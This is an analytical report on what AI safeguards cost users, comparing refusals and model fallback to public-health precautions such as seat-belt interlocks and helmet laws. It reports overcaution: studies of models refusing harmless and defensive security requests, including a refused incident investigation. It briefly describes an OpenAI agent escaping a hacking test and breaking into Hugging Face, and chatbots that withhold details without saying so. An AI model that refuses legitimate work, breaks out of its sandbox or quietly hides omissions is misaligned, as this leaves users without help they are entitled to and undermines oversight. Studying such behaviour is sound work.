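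Fallback still lowers performance, and Anthropic's coding results suggest that it may happen when the better model matters most. On Terminal-Bench, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Fable 5 fell back in about a fifth of attempts. If those attempts had been a random sample, it should have lost about a fifth of the 5.3-point gap between the other two models, or 1.1 points, but it lost 3.7. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so chance could explain part of the difference. But paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, found a similar loss in Anthropic's results for the next version, Fable 5.1, whose hacking safeguards lowered its Terminal-Bench score by 5.1 points. According to paddo, the affected tasks had nothing to do with hacking.

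Fallback also made it difficult for anyone outside Anthropic to measure Fable 5. Every task on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, triggered it, so a tester who accepted the substitute answers would have measured Opus 4.8 instead. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch in a separate log, which testers had to search to find out which model had done the work. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% for those in which Opus 4.8 took over. A business choosing between models needs to know how often its own work would trigger fallback, and it can't learn that from a published score.

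### Costs without a flag

Some safeguards burden people whose requests never trigger a classifier. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended "zero data retention" for these models, under which the provider stores none of a customer's prompts or answers. Anthropic's June terms also made zero data retention unavailable in any workspace where people could use these models. A law firm that turned on Fable 5 for one team could therefore lose zero data retention for colleagues in the same workspace who used only older models.

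Anthropic promised to log all human access to the stored data and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, with exceptions for safety investigations and legal duties. Those protections may satisfy many customers, but Lutkus warned people in law, healthcare and finance to think about the policy before giving Fable 5 another sensitive document. ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have stored the private test questions.

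Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that some attackers steal a business customer's login details, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring the traffic. The company therefore had a reason to monitor even its most respectable customers, since a thief could misuse the account of a bank that poses no danger itself.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic let eligible business customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, which it intended to allow until it could offer a system that keeps the records in cloud storage the customer controls. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the new model as a response to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to pressure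 from large companies and names Microsoft among those that had reacted to the retention rule. The exemption went to organisations with a good deal of bargaining power, while ordinary subscribers had no comparable way to negotiate.

Safeguards also create extra work for developers. When a classifier blocks an API request, the system returns the standard web code for success, along with a note that the model stopped. A program that checks only for error codes could treat the blocked request as completed. Every developer who wants to avoid this has to write code to handle blocks, even if their users never cause one.

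Anthropic also charges for some requests that Fable models refuse to answer. The rules depend on when the block occurs and on its subject:

- If the block comes before any output, Anthropic charges for requests about biology, attempts to copy the model and advanced AI development, but not for requests in other categories.
- If the block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and for the output up to that point.
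- If Opus then answers instead, the customer pays separately for that answer, less a credit for some of the cost of processing the text again.

The company says it charges for blocks in the first group to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. An attacker who tries thousands of phrasings would run up a large bill, but the charge applies to honest customers too. At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens, which are short fragments of words. At that price, a biologist who submitted 50,000 tokens of laboratory notes would pay 50 cents for a request that Fable 5 refused, then Opus's price for the answer.

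### ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions

OpenAI's restrictions on ChatGPT in 2025 made it worse for many users in ways that benchmarks would mostly not measure. On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He acknowledged that this had made it less useful and less enjoyable for many users without mental health problems, and said that OpenAI could now safely relax most of the restrictions.

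Many of the complaints concerned rerouting. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending sensitive or emotional messages to a different model than the one the user had chosen. Those who objected included paying subscribers who had picked GPT-4o, an older model they found warmer. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked. Fable 5's apps, by contrast, announce each switch.

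OpenAI sent these messages to newer models that reason before they reply, so the replies might well have scored higher on a test of ability. Users lost a tone they liked and control over which model they talked to. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates included the share of messages that showed signs of distress, but not the number of ordinary messages the company had rerouted. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how many people without mental health problems bore these losses to protect people who had them.

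In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating which accounts belonged to people under 18 so that it could apply stricter rules to them. In February it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, noting that only 0.1% of users still chose that model on a given day. Given ChatGPT's size, that was probably still hundreds of thousands of people.

Age estimation spares most adults the strictest rules but creates a new kind of false positive when it mistakes an adult for a teenager. Altman wrote in September 2025 that ChatGPT should help adults, but not teenagers, write a story that depicts a suicide. A novelist mistaken for a teenager therefore loses that help until they prove their age.

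### Why harmless requests meet refusals

Research on smaller models helps explain why the same kinds of people keep running into safeguards. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on 20,000 ordinary exchanges and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. After training, the two larger models refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest refused more than 75%. But the models also began to refuse over 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

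According to Lu and colleagues, this happens because teaching a model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse any other prompt that affects its parameters in a similar way. They measured that similarity and found that harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes stayed close throughout training, so refusals of both rose together. Fable 5's refusal rates suggest that a large developer can do far better, although the two results are not directly comparable because Anthropic used different prompts.

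Adding more safeguards makes the problem worse. If seven safeguards each wrongly blocked 1% of requests, and their errors were independent, together they would block 6.8% (1 − 0.99⁷). Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, built a stack of seven around a small open model. Based on the safeguards' individual refusal rates, the full stack was expected to refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%.

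One likely reason is that the safeguards run in sequence and some of them alter the prompt. One swaps characters in the text and another adds an instruction that encourages the model to refuse, so a later safeguard may react to something the user never wrote. The stack was experimental and built around an old, fairly weak model, so the 83% figure is weak evidence of the rate in a commercial product. Still, companies that test each safeguard separately can seriously underestimate what users will experience.

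Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that a safeguard's false positive rate on one kind of harmless text does not carry over to another. They set several of the safeguards to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, but that rate did not hold on other harmless collections. A company that tunes a filter on typical traffic can't assume that the filter will wrongly block a toxicologist's requests at the same rate.

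### People whose work resembles an attack

Safeguards most burden people whose ordinary work resembles what the safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic, for example, does not recommend its Fable models for professional biology research or drug development. A hospital doctor treating a poisoning may have similar trouble, because the filter still covers toxicology. Crime writers may too, because their requests can resemble real plans, though the studies described here did not test this.

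The best measurements concern computer security. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, examined 2,390 legitimate requests from an American college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The three models tested refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but the rate varied widely by task. The models never refused to help analyse logs, a task that shares little vocabulary with attacks. They refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8% of requests to help harden a system, which means closing weaknesses an attacker might use.

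The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of those that did not. They also refused more often when students said that they were defenders or had permission (21.8%) than when students gave no such explanation (11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to treat such statements as suspicious because attackers often make them falsely.

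Students may have been more likely to explain themselves when asking for something sensitive, which would produce the same pattern. To check, the researchers removed the mention of permission from the refused requests that had one and tried again. The refusal rate for that set of tasks dropped from 21.8% to 13.7%. This supports their explanation, but some of the drop may be due to chance, since a model that refuses a request once may answer the same request on a second attempt.

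The study also counted vague or evasive answers as refusals, and it tested models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and the open model Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. Newer models may behave differently, but Anthropic still tells people who use Fable models for security work to expect frequent fallbacks.

In July 2026, safeguards hindered the investigation of a real attack. *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент* ("AI refused to investigate an incident"), a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026), describes how an OpenAI agent escaped from a test of its hacking abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff asked Claude Opus and Fable to help reconstruct what the agent had done, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack almost the same way as carrying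 one out. The staff then installed GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers, and used it to finish the investigation.

David Bianco of Cisco Talos, a security research group, calls this burden a "safety penalty" and points out that attackers can avoid it by running a less restricted model themselves. Defenders can do the same, as Hugging Face did, but only if they have the engineers and computers for it. A small security team responding to a break-in may have to reword its requests until the model accepts one, or do the analysis by hand while the attacker is still in the network.

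## Why users notice the cost and not the benefit

A security analyst who loses an hour to a refusal notices the lost time, but nobody can name the attack that the same safeguard stopped or the people it would have hurt. Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, began with this difficulty in *The Paradox of Disease Prevention* (2013), an essay on why people celebrate prevention in principle and resist it in practice. He wrote that prevention's successes are invisible, lack drama and often come late, and that the people who pay for prevention are often not the ones who benefit. He added that people come to accept avoidable harm as normal and blame themselves more for harm they cause by acting than for harm they allow by doing nothing.

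Most of this also applies to an AI filter. When the filter wrongly blocks a question, the company has done something to an identifiable person, whereas if it failed to stop an attack, someone else would have committed the crime.

Simon Chapman, an Australian public health researcher, illustrated prevention's lack of drama by imagining a television series about it to rival a popular hospital documentary. In *The paradox of prevention* (2001), he suggested the trailer "Tune in next week to see if Betty's blood pressure is still down!" He also reported that Australian road deaths fell from 3,321 in 1981 to 1,759 in 1999. At the old rate, about 1,560 more people would have died that year, and none of the people who were spared can know it.

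Road safety officials can point to a falling number of deaths, but a company that wants to stop its model from helping anyone build a biological weapon starts with no such cases, so the best possible result is that the number stays at zero.

### One trip or forty thousand

Even people who believe in a precaution may skip it if the danger seems too small. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tried to explain why so few American drivers wore seat belts when most knew they were effective. They estimated that one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Drivers therefore learned from almost every trip that the belt had been unnecessary, because they had either saved themselves the trouble without coming to harm or put up with the discomfort for no benefit they could see.

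The three psychologists had found something similar in an earlier experiment, in which people managed an imaginary farm and chose which hazards to insure against. Each hazard had the same expected loss, about $495, and each policy cost $500. When a hazard had a one in four chance of causing a $1,980 loss, 73% bought the insurance. When it had a one in 500 chance of causing a $247,500 loss, enough to lose the farm, only 33% did. Standard economic theory predicts the opposite, because insurance is worth most against a loss that would ruin you. The players seem to have preferred policies that were likely to pay out.

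For the seat belt study, Slovic and colleagues recruited 79 people, mostly students, through the University of Oregon newspaper and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups read about the same danger, but one saw the risks of a single trip and the other saw the risks of 40,000 trips, or about fifty years of driving. Over that many trips, the chance of dying is about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury is about 33%.

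| | Single-trip figures | Lifetime figures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to change their own use of seat belts | 10% | 39% |
| Favoured a law requiring belts or air bags | 54% | 78% |

The groups differed in more than the numbers they read. Those who read the single-trip figures also read that belts were "just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that they were "quite important", so some of the gap may be people agreeing with what they had just read. The sample was also small, with about 40 people in each group, so the 24-point gap in support for a law is compatible with a true difference of anywhere from about 4 points to about 44. Nobody checked whether the participants went on to wear their belts, a weakness that Slovic and colleagues acknowledged.

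An AI company might describe the benefit of its safeguards over years of use instead of one conversation at a time. This could work for a safeguard against distress, since people are less sure they will avoid it for the next ten years than for tonight, but it is less promising for a weapons filter. A longer period also includes more false positives.

People can also react strongly to rare dangers. Slovic and colleagues noted that the public reacted this way to the possibility of a nuclear reactor accident. They attributed this to people having no direct experience of reactors running safely and relying on the news, which covered breakdowns far more than uneventful days. Reactions to AI catastrophe may be partly similar. Someone who reads about engineered pandemics may rate the danger highly, yet resent a chatbot's filter after hundreds of uneventful conversations.

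### The loss of a freedom

Psychological reactance is the resistance people feel when something threatens a freedom they believed they had. The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory in 1966, and it predicts that people want a thing more after somebody takes it away. In the early 1970s the Miami area banned laundry detergents containing phosphates, which pollute water, and the ban allowed an early test of the theory. *Elimination of Phosphate Detergents and Psychological Reactance* (Mazis, Settle and Leslie, 1973) compared the opinions of women there with those of women in Tampa, where the detergents were still on sale. The Miami women thought more highly of the banned products.

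Reactance would produce that result, but so would experience with the substitutes. The Miami women had been forced to try them, and if the substitutes cleaned less well, a higher opinion of phosphates was accurate. Resentment of a restriction is hard to separate from knowledge of its drawbacks, including when the restriction is on AI.

One way to separate the effect of a restriction from the effect of its wording is to keep the restriction the same and change only how it is phrased. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, asked 158 people to imagine they were about to do something inadvisable, such as buying a bigger television they should have saved for or watering the garden with a hose. A chatbot then tried to talk them out of it. One version told them flatly what they should and should not do, and another politely suggested the alternative. A third used staged hesitations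 and slips of the tongue to make its disapproval seem accidental.

The blunt version provoked the most reactance and persuaded people least. People found the polite version dull, but it persuaded them most and made them feel less angry and less threatened in their freedom. The advice was much the same in every version, so most of the difference presumably came from the tone. However, the polite messages sometimes included a reason, such as the benefit to the person's health, and the blunt ones generally did not.

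These participants could ignore the chatbot and buy the television. A refusal leaves no such choice, so the theory predicts a stronger reaction to it. It also predicts that people will resent losing something they are used to more than never having had it. In 2025, OpenAI rerouted emotional messages, which took a familiar model away from people while they were using it. If the theory is right, this should have caused more anger than a filter that was in place at a model's launch. Cox and colleagues did not test either prediction.

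### One blocked user and many protected strangers

Fineberg's list of obstacles also includes the weak emotional effect of "statistical lives", people who will be saved but whom nobody can identify in advance. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) reported the best-known experiment on this in *Sympathy and Callousness*. They paid people five dollars to fill in a questionnaire, then gave them a chance to donate some of it to a charity working on hunger in Africa. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. People who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have reduced sympathy for the girl.

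If this effect is strong, it puts safeguards at a serious disadvantage. A person wrongly blocked by a filter is identifiable and often has a screenshot to share. The joke that Fable 5 would not explain how babies are made spread without any statistics. The filter's benefit is a slightly lower probability of harm for everyone, so it is hard to identify anyone it protected.

However, the effect is much weaker than the famous experiment suggests. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results in *The Identifiable Victim Effect* and found an average correlation of only 0.05, which means that identifying the victim explained about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in how people responded. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) reran two of the 2007 studies for *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* and found no effect. This was not an exact repeat, because their participants made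 hypothetical donations, while the original ones gave up real money. Maier and his colleagues also found signs that journals had been more likely to publish positive results. They suggest that people are mostly insensitive to how many victims there are, and not especially generous to one they can identify.

That would still be bad for safeguards, because the case for a filter rests entirely on the number of people a catastrophe would hurt. But it gives much less reason to think that a sad story about a blocked user will outweigh any statistic.

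### Telling people that a policy works

If people resist precautions because they can't see the benefit, showing it to them should help. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies* (Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues, 2020) collected the experiments that had tested this, mostly in the United States and mostly on health policies such as taxes on unhealthy food. In each, some participants read evidence that a policy worked and others did not, and then all of them said how much they supported it.

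Across 35 studies with 30,858 participants, evidence that a policy works raised support for it by 0.11 standard deviations. For a policy with 50% support, that is equivalent to a rise to 54%, with a plausible range of 53% to 56%. In another ten studies, evidence that a policy failed or did harm lowered support from 50% to 44%.

Reynolds and colleagues rated 26 of the 35 effectiveness studies at high risk of bias, usually because the researchers had not validated their question about support. The nine better studies gave almost the same estimate, 0.12. The effect of negative evidence is less certain. Seven of the ten studies that tested it were rated at high risk of bias, and the other three together showed no clear effect.

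Not being able to see the benefit is an obstacle, but showing it to people changes few minds. The rise is far smaller than the 24 points in the seat belt study, where participants also read an argument and were the ones being protected. In most of the pooled experiments, nobody argued the other side, whereas a company that publishes evidence for its filter will be competing with users who publish the refusals they received.

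The company would first need evidence to publish. A government proposing a tax on sugary drinks can forecast a fall in obesity. For a filter against catastrophic misuse, the closest evidence is indirect, such as tests of how much the unfiltered model helps a novice, or counts of blocked attempts. It is mildly encouraging that messages admitting uncertainty did not do detectably worse than messages that sounded sure, although the comparison was too weak to rule out a difference.

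### How users react to refusals

Experiments on AI refusals mostly measure how users feel about being refused. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) ran two studies, one on requests a chatbot technically couldn't meet and one on requests its policies forbade. They compared four kinds of denial: a brief one with no reason, a factual one, one that expressed an opinion, and one that steered the user towards something else. People found the brief denial the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked being steered elsewhere.

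In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) also varied why the user was asking. They gave 480 people in the United States eight questions each to put to a chatbot, together with a motive to imagine. For example, one participant would ask as a medical student how vaccines work, and another would ask the same question as someone writing a speech that falsely claims vaccines are harmful. The chatbot then answered in full, refused outright, refused with an explanation, offered a safer topic, or gave a general answer that left out the usable details without saying so, which the researchers call partial compliance. Participants rated each response from 1 to 7.

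| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Seemed transparent | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with explanation | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Offer of a safer topic | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Outright refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

An explanation made a refusal seem much more transparent but only a little less annoying. Partial compliance did far better on everything except transparency, where it scored about the same as an explained refusal even though the AI concealed what it was doing. Part of its advantage must be that people got more information. But participants also thought the AI had largely done what they asked, so they may have been less frustrated because many didn't realise anything was missing.

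The motive people imagined having made almost no difference to how they rated responses. Even when Zheng and colleagues asked how ethically appropriate a response was, the type of response accounted for 22% of the variation in the ratings and the motive for less than 0.1%. People who had just imagined wanting to spread lies about vaccines were no happier to be refused than people with innocent motives, and on several measures they were less happy.

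I wouldn't conclude from this that users notice the downside of a refusal but overlook its benefit. The questions included ones about the benefits of a balanced diet and the impact of inflation on everyday life, and refusing to answer those seems to have little benefit for users to notice.

Refusing to explain inflation to a dishonest speechwriter protects nobody, because the same explanation is in any textbook. Participants may have correctly judged that these refusals had no benefit. They were also role-playing, and Zheng and colleagues could not check how seriously they took their roles.

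### Votes against refusals

Real users with their own questions behave similarly. On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt, read answers from two AI models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, examined 49,938 of these contests and trained a classifier to separate ethical refusals, where a model declined because a request was unsafe or improper, from technical ones, where a model said it lacked the ability or the information.

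| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Users penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, though neither gave them an answer. Pasch suggests that a technical refusal sounds like a limit of the machine, while an ethical one sounds like a judgement of the person. Zappavigna (2025) supports this idea in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, which analyses the language of chatbot refusals and finds that they tend to open with an apology and then raise the moral stakes.

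Voters may also reject some refusals more often than others because they lose more from them, even if they don't feel judged. If one model says it can't look up today's gold price, the other probably can't either, and an ordinary-looking answer may be a guess, so a voter could sensibly prefer the honest refusal. But when one model declines to write a rude joke, the other usually writes a perfectly good one.

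Pasch also ran the prompts behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for categories such as violence, hate and illegal activity. The tool did not flag 70% of them, and many of those were jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% of their contests, while refusals of flagged prompts won 11%, and refusals of prompts about illegal activity won 15%. Voters were somewhat more forgiving when a refusal had an obvious purpose. But people who ask for something illegal presumably want it, and the votes don't include the people it might hurt.

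Longer refusals did better, which Pasch takes as a sign that users appreciate the effort of an explanation. But voters on the site seem to like long answers in general, so this may have little to do with refusals. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with a 9-point rise in an ethical refusal's chance of winning, and a rise of about 8 points for answers overall.

People are also willing to accept worse answers to avoid a refusal. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used votes from the same site, since renamed LMArena, to estimate how users weigh a model's quality against the risk that it will refuse. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which let weaker open models compete for risky prompts.

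### Wanting the rule for everyone else

The clearest experiment on people who do see the benefit concerns self-driving cars. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) asked Americans in online surveys what such a car should do if it could save several pedestrians only by killing its passenger. In one survey of 182 people, 76% said it would be more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants also wanted other people to buy cars that worked this way, but for themselves they preferred a car that protected its passengers.

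Participants didn't want the government to settle the matter, either. Asked how likely they were to buy a self-driving car, on a scale from 0 to 100, they gave a median answer of 59 if the cars were unregulated and 21 if the law required the cars to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues pointed out that such a law could increase deaths overall if it kept people in ordinary cars, which crash more often.

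Everyone in these surveys knew the benefit, because the question included how many pedestrians would live. They approved of the rule but did not want to be the one harmed by it, which is a conflict of interest rather than a mistake. Similarly, a person can, without contradiction, tell a pollster that AI companies should block dangerous biology and then cancel a subscription because the filter blocked a homework question. The parallel has limits. An AI user risks a worse answer while the passenger risks death, so a smaller appeal to fairness might be enough to persuade the AI user. Respondents were also answering about cars that almost nobody had ridden in yet.

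### Misjudgement or a real loss

A simpler explanation than the psychological one is that users complain because safeguards make them worse off. Some users do lose on balance, as the arithmetic of false positives showed, and a virologist can notice that loss without being biased. Even with seat belts, where the wearer gets the whole benefit, Slovic and colleagues saw "an element of rationality" in going without one. They described officials and motorists as looking at the same danger from different positions, each with some justification.

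If people object because they can't see the benefit, good evidence of it should win many of them over, and the pooled experiments put the gain at about four points. If they object because they lose, complaints should come mainly from the people a filter blocks most often. The anger over Fable 5 partly fits this second explanation, since much of it was about biology and interrupted work. But the jokes also reached people whose own questions had gone through, and personal loss can't explain why they minded.

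Users' reactions to wording are the best evidence that they respond to more than the loss itself. Wester and colleagues found that a bare denial annoyed people more than a factual one, although neither gave them what they had asked for. Cox and colleagues found that much the same advice provoked different levels of anger depending on how it was worded. Still, the content of the answer seems to matter more than courtesy. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, an explanation recovered only about a fifth of the satisfaction lost to an outright refusal, while partial compliance, which gave people some of what they wanted, recovered nearly three-fifths. Partial compliance also hid the restriction, however, which may account for some of the difference.

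None of these experiments compared users who gain from a safeguard with users who lose from it, so they can't show how much of the objection comes from each source. A company could learn more by counting how often its classifiers wrongly block each user, then surveying all users, including those never blocked, about the safeguards. If opinion among the unblocked is nearly as bad as among the blocked, personal loss can't be the main reason. If it is much better, the problem is concentrated among blocked users, such as the virologist, and explaining catastrophic risk to them won't solve it.

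## Backlash and acceptance in public health

Governments imposed small burdens on whole populations long before AI companies did, and public reactions have varied widely. Some of these rules lasted little more than a year, while others met fierce opposition at first but now seem so ordinary that few people think of them as restrictions. The United States has had seat belt rules of both kinds.

### The car that would not start

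Most American drivers in the early 1970s had seat belts but did not use them. From August 1973, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration required an ignition interlock in new cars without automatic protection such as air bags. The car would not start until the driver and any front-seat passenger had buckled up.

The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) reports that observers in six urban areas saw 59% of drivers wearing a belt in 1974 cars, which had the interlock, compared with 28% in 1973 cars, which had only a warning light and buzzer. A survey of 19 cities found a similar increase. Belt use then declined as owners disconnected the device or found ways around it.

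Drivers also complained to Congress, which the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw says received more letters about the interlock than about the Saturday Night Massacre, when President Nixon had the Watergate prosecutor dismissed. In October 1974 Congress barred the agency from requiring interlocks or any warning buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. The agency settled for a reminder of four to eight seconds. In a test on rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1% of drivers with the short reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder. The backlash had therefore also ruled out milder measures, such as longer buzzers, that might have worked.

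The agency had some warning from a study of rental cars it paid for before it made the rule. Drivers with the interlock buckled up on 56% of trips, compared with about 50% for drivers with only a buzzer and light, and a third of each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car. The Transportation Research Board blames the failure on poor trials and a public that was not ready. It also points out that the interlock stopped people from idling the engine or driving at very low speed without a belt, when they were in little danger.

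According to Marist Poll, only 11% to 14% of Americans wore seat belts at the time, which partly explains the opposition. The interlock made most drivers buckle up on every trip, which they had never been in the habit of doing.

### Motorcycle helmets

Supporters of motorcycle helmet laws had much better evidence, and most American states still abandoned them. By 1975, under threat of losing federal highway money, 47 states required helmets. Congress removed the threat in 1976, and many states soon repealed their laws. *Paternalism and Its Discontents*, a 2007 history of the dispute by Marian Moses Jones and Ronald Bayer, describes how this happened again. Congress brought back a milder penalty in 1991 and dropped it in 1995, and six more states loosened their laws between 1997 and 2003. Most of them kept a requirement for younger riders.

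Jones and Bayer collected the following results from studies of five of those states.

| State | Year of repeal | Reported rise in motorcyclist deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | 1997 | 21% |
| Texas | 1997 | 31% |
| Kentucky | 1998 | 50% |
| Louisiana | 1999 | 100% |
| Florida | 2000 | 25% |

Most of these appear to be raw counts of deaths. More people may have taken up riding in those years, so repeal may not explain the whole rise. In *The human cost of allowing unhelmeted motorcycling in the United States*, Teoh (2025) compared helmet use in states that required helmets for all riders with use in states that did not, and estimated that universal helmet laws in every state would have saved more than 22,000 lives between 1976 and 2022.

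Many opponents did not dispute such figures. At a 1989 Senate hearing, Daniel Patrick Moynihan compared helmet laws to compulsory immunisation. James Jeffords replied that an unvaccinated person endangers others while a rider without a helmet endangers only himself, and asked whether the government would regulate diets next. Robert Ford, who had led a successful campaign to repeal the Massachusetts seat-belt law, accepted that belts made people safer but objected to the government telling him to be safe.

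Other opponents of helmet laws disputed the facts. According to *Repeal of the Pennsylvania motorcycle helmet law*, campaigners there claimed that helmets made spinal injuries more likely, but medical experts said there was no evidence for this. Insurers and hospitals warned that everyone would pay for the extra injuries. Jones and Bayer think supporters of the laws were wrong to rely on this cost to others, because it concealed their main motive of protecting riders from their own decisions. The cost argument was also easy to answer by requiring insurance, and several states let adults ride without a helmet if they had $10,000 of medical coverage.

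Motorcyclists were a small group who cared a great deal about helmet laws, while hardly anyone else thought about them. One activist told the others that "the world is run by those who bother to show up". Louisiana restored its helmet law in 2004, but the campaign against such laws continues. Jalopnik's *Republican Plan To Ban DC Helmet Laws First Step Toward Rolling Back* describes a 2026 proposal in Congress to stop Washington, DC, from enforcing its helmet law. One of the sponsors presents the proposal as a first step towards ending such laws elsewhere.

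### Denmark's fat tax

In October 2011 Denmark introduced the world's first tax on saturated fat, which raised the price of butter, cheese, meat and many processed foods. In November 2012 parliament voted to repeal the tax, which lasted 15 months in total.

The Conversation's *Denmark scraps fat tax in another Big Food victory* lists the government's reasons for repeal as higher prices, the risk to Danish jobs, and shoppers crossing into Germany and Sweden for cheaper food. Bødker, Pisinger and colleagues describe in *The rise and fall of the world's first fat tax* how the food industry fought the tax by threatening lawsuits, predicting economic losses, casting doubt on the evidence and asking for delay. Some nutrition researchers opposed it too. *The Danish tax on saturated fat* found that few people in politics defended the tax, and that politicians who had talked a good deal about health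 when introducing it barely mentioned health when repealing it.

Health may never have been the tax's main purpose. *Taxation of the fat content of foods for reducing their consumption*, a review of the evidence, reports that the government set the rate to raise a particular sum to help pay for lower taxes on work. The government planned to monitor the revenue closely but made no plans to monitor health. Nobody published an evaluation of the tax's effect on health while it was in force, so its defenders had no results to cite.

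*Improving food environments and tackling obesity* describes a study of about 2,000 households, which later found that purchases of butter, margarine and oils fell by 10% to 15% in the tax's first nine months, although part of the fall came from people stocking up beforehand. Other researchers later estimated that Danes ate 4% less saturated fat and that the tax would have saved 123 lives a year. In a country of 5.6 million, that is about one chance in 45,000 per person each year. Shoppers could see the price of butter but could not have noticed a benefit that small.

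### How seat-belt laws succeeded

Ten years after Congress banned the interlock, New York became the first state to require seat belt use. By 1992, 42 states and the District of Columbia had such laws, and belt use had risen from 14% to 62%, according to Transportation Research Board figures. The laws took eight years to reach about the same level of use that the interlock had produced in new cars within a year. But the laws lasted, and belt use reached 75% in 2002.

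Seat belt laws were not popular everywhere at first. Giubilini and Savulescu's *Vaccination, Risks, and Freedom* cites a 1985 survey in which 40% of New Englanders opposed them. Some states let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, and in a later survey, 71% of people in those states supported that power. The two surveys asked different questions in different places, so they give only a rough idea of how far opinion moved. The rise in seat belt use is much better documented.

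A driver could ignore a seat-belt law and still get to work. In most states, police could fine an unbelted driver only if they had already stopped the car for something else. This weakened the laws, and in 2002 belt use was 69% in those states, compared with 80% in states where police could stop drivers just for not wearing a belt. But weak enforcement probably made the laws easier to pass and accept, and states could strengthen them once most people were already wearing belts.

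The car industry also lobbied hard for seat-belt laws. In 1984 the federal government told carmakers to fit air bags or automatic belts, but offered to drop the requirement if states covering two-thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws. The industry's heavy spending on this campaign weakens the case for treating seat belts as proof that the public comes to accept sensible precautions.

Britain made motorcycle helmets compulsory in 1973 but front seat belts only in 1983. In *Paternalism in Historical Context*, Weston (2023) argues that accusations of paternalism hurt the seat-belt proposal more than the helmet one, partly because of who would have to obey it. She also thinks ten years of regular debate helped the seat-belt law by making it seem inevitable. Drivers therefore had years to get used to the idea before they had to comply.

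### Smoking in Irish pubs

In March 2004 Ireland banned smoking in indoor workplaces, including pubs and restaurants. Publicans had warned that they would lose customers. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues asked Irish smokers before the ban and again afterwards whether they supported a complete ban in each kind of place.

| Place | Smokers in favour before | Smokers in favour after |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 43% | 67% |
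| Restaurants | 45% | 77% |
| Pubs | 13% | 46% |

Even after the law took effect, fewer than half of the Irish smokers supported a complete ban in pubs, yet 83% said the law as a whole was a good or very good thing. Fong and colleagues also interviewed smokers in the United Kingdom, which had no such law at the time. Support rose less there, so Irish opinion is unlikely to have simply followed a general trend.

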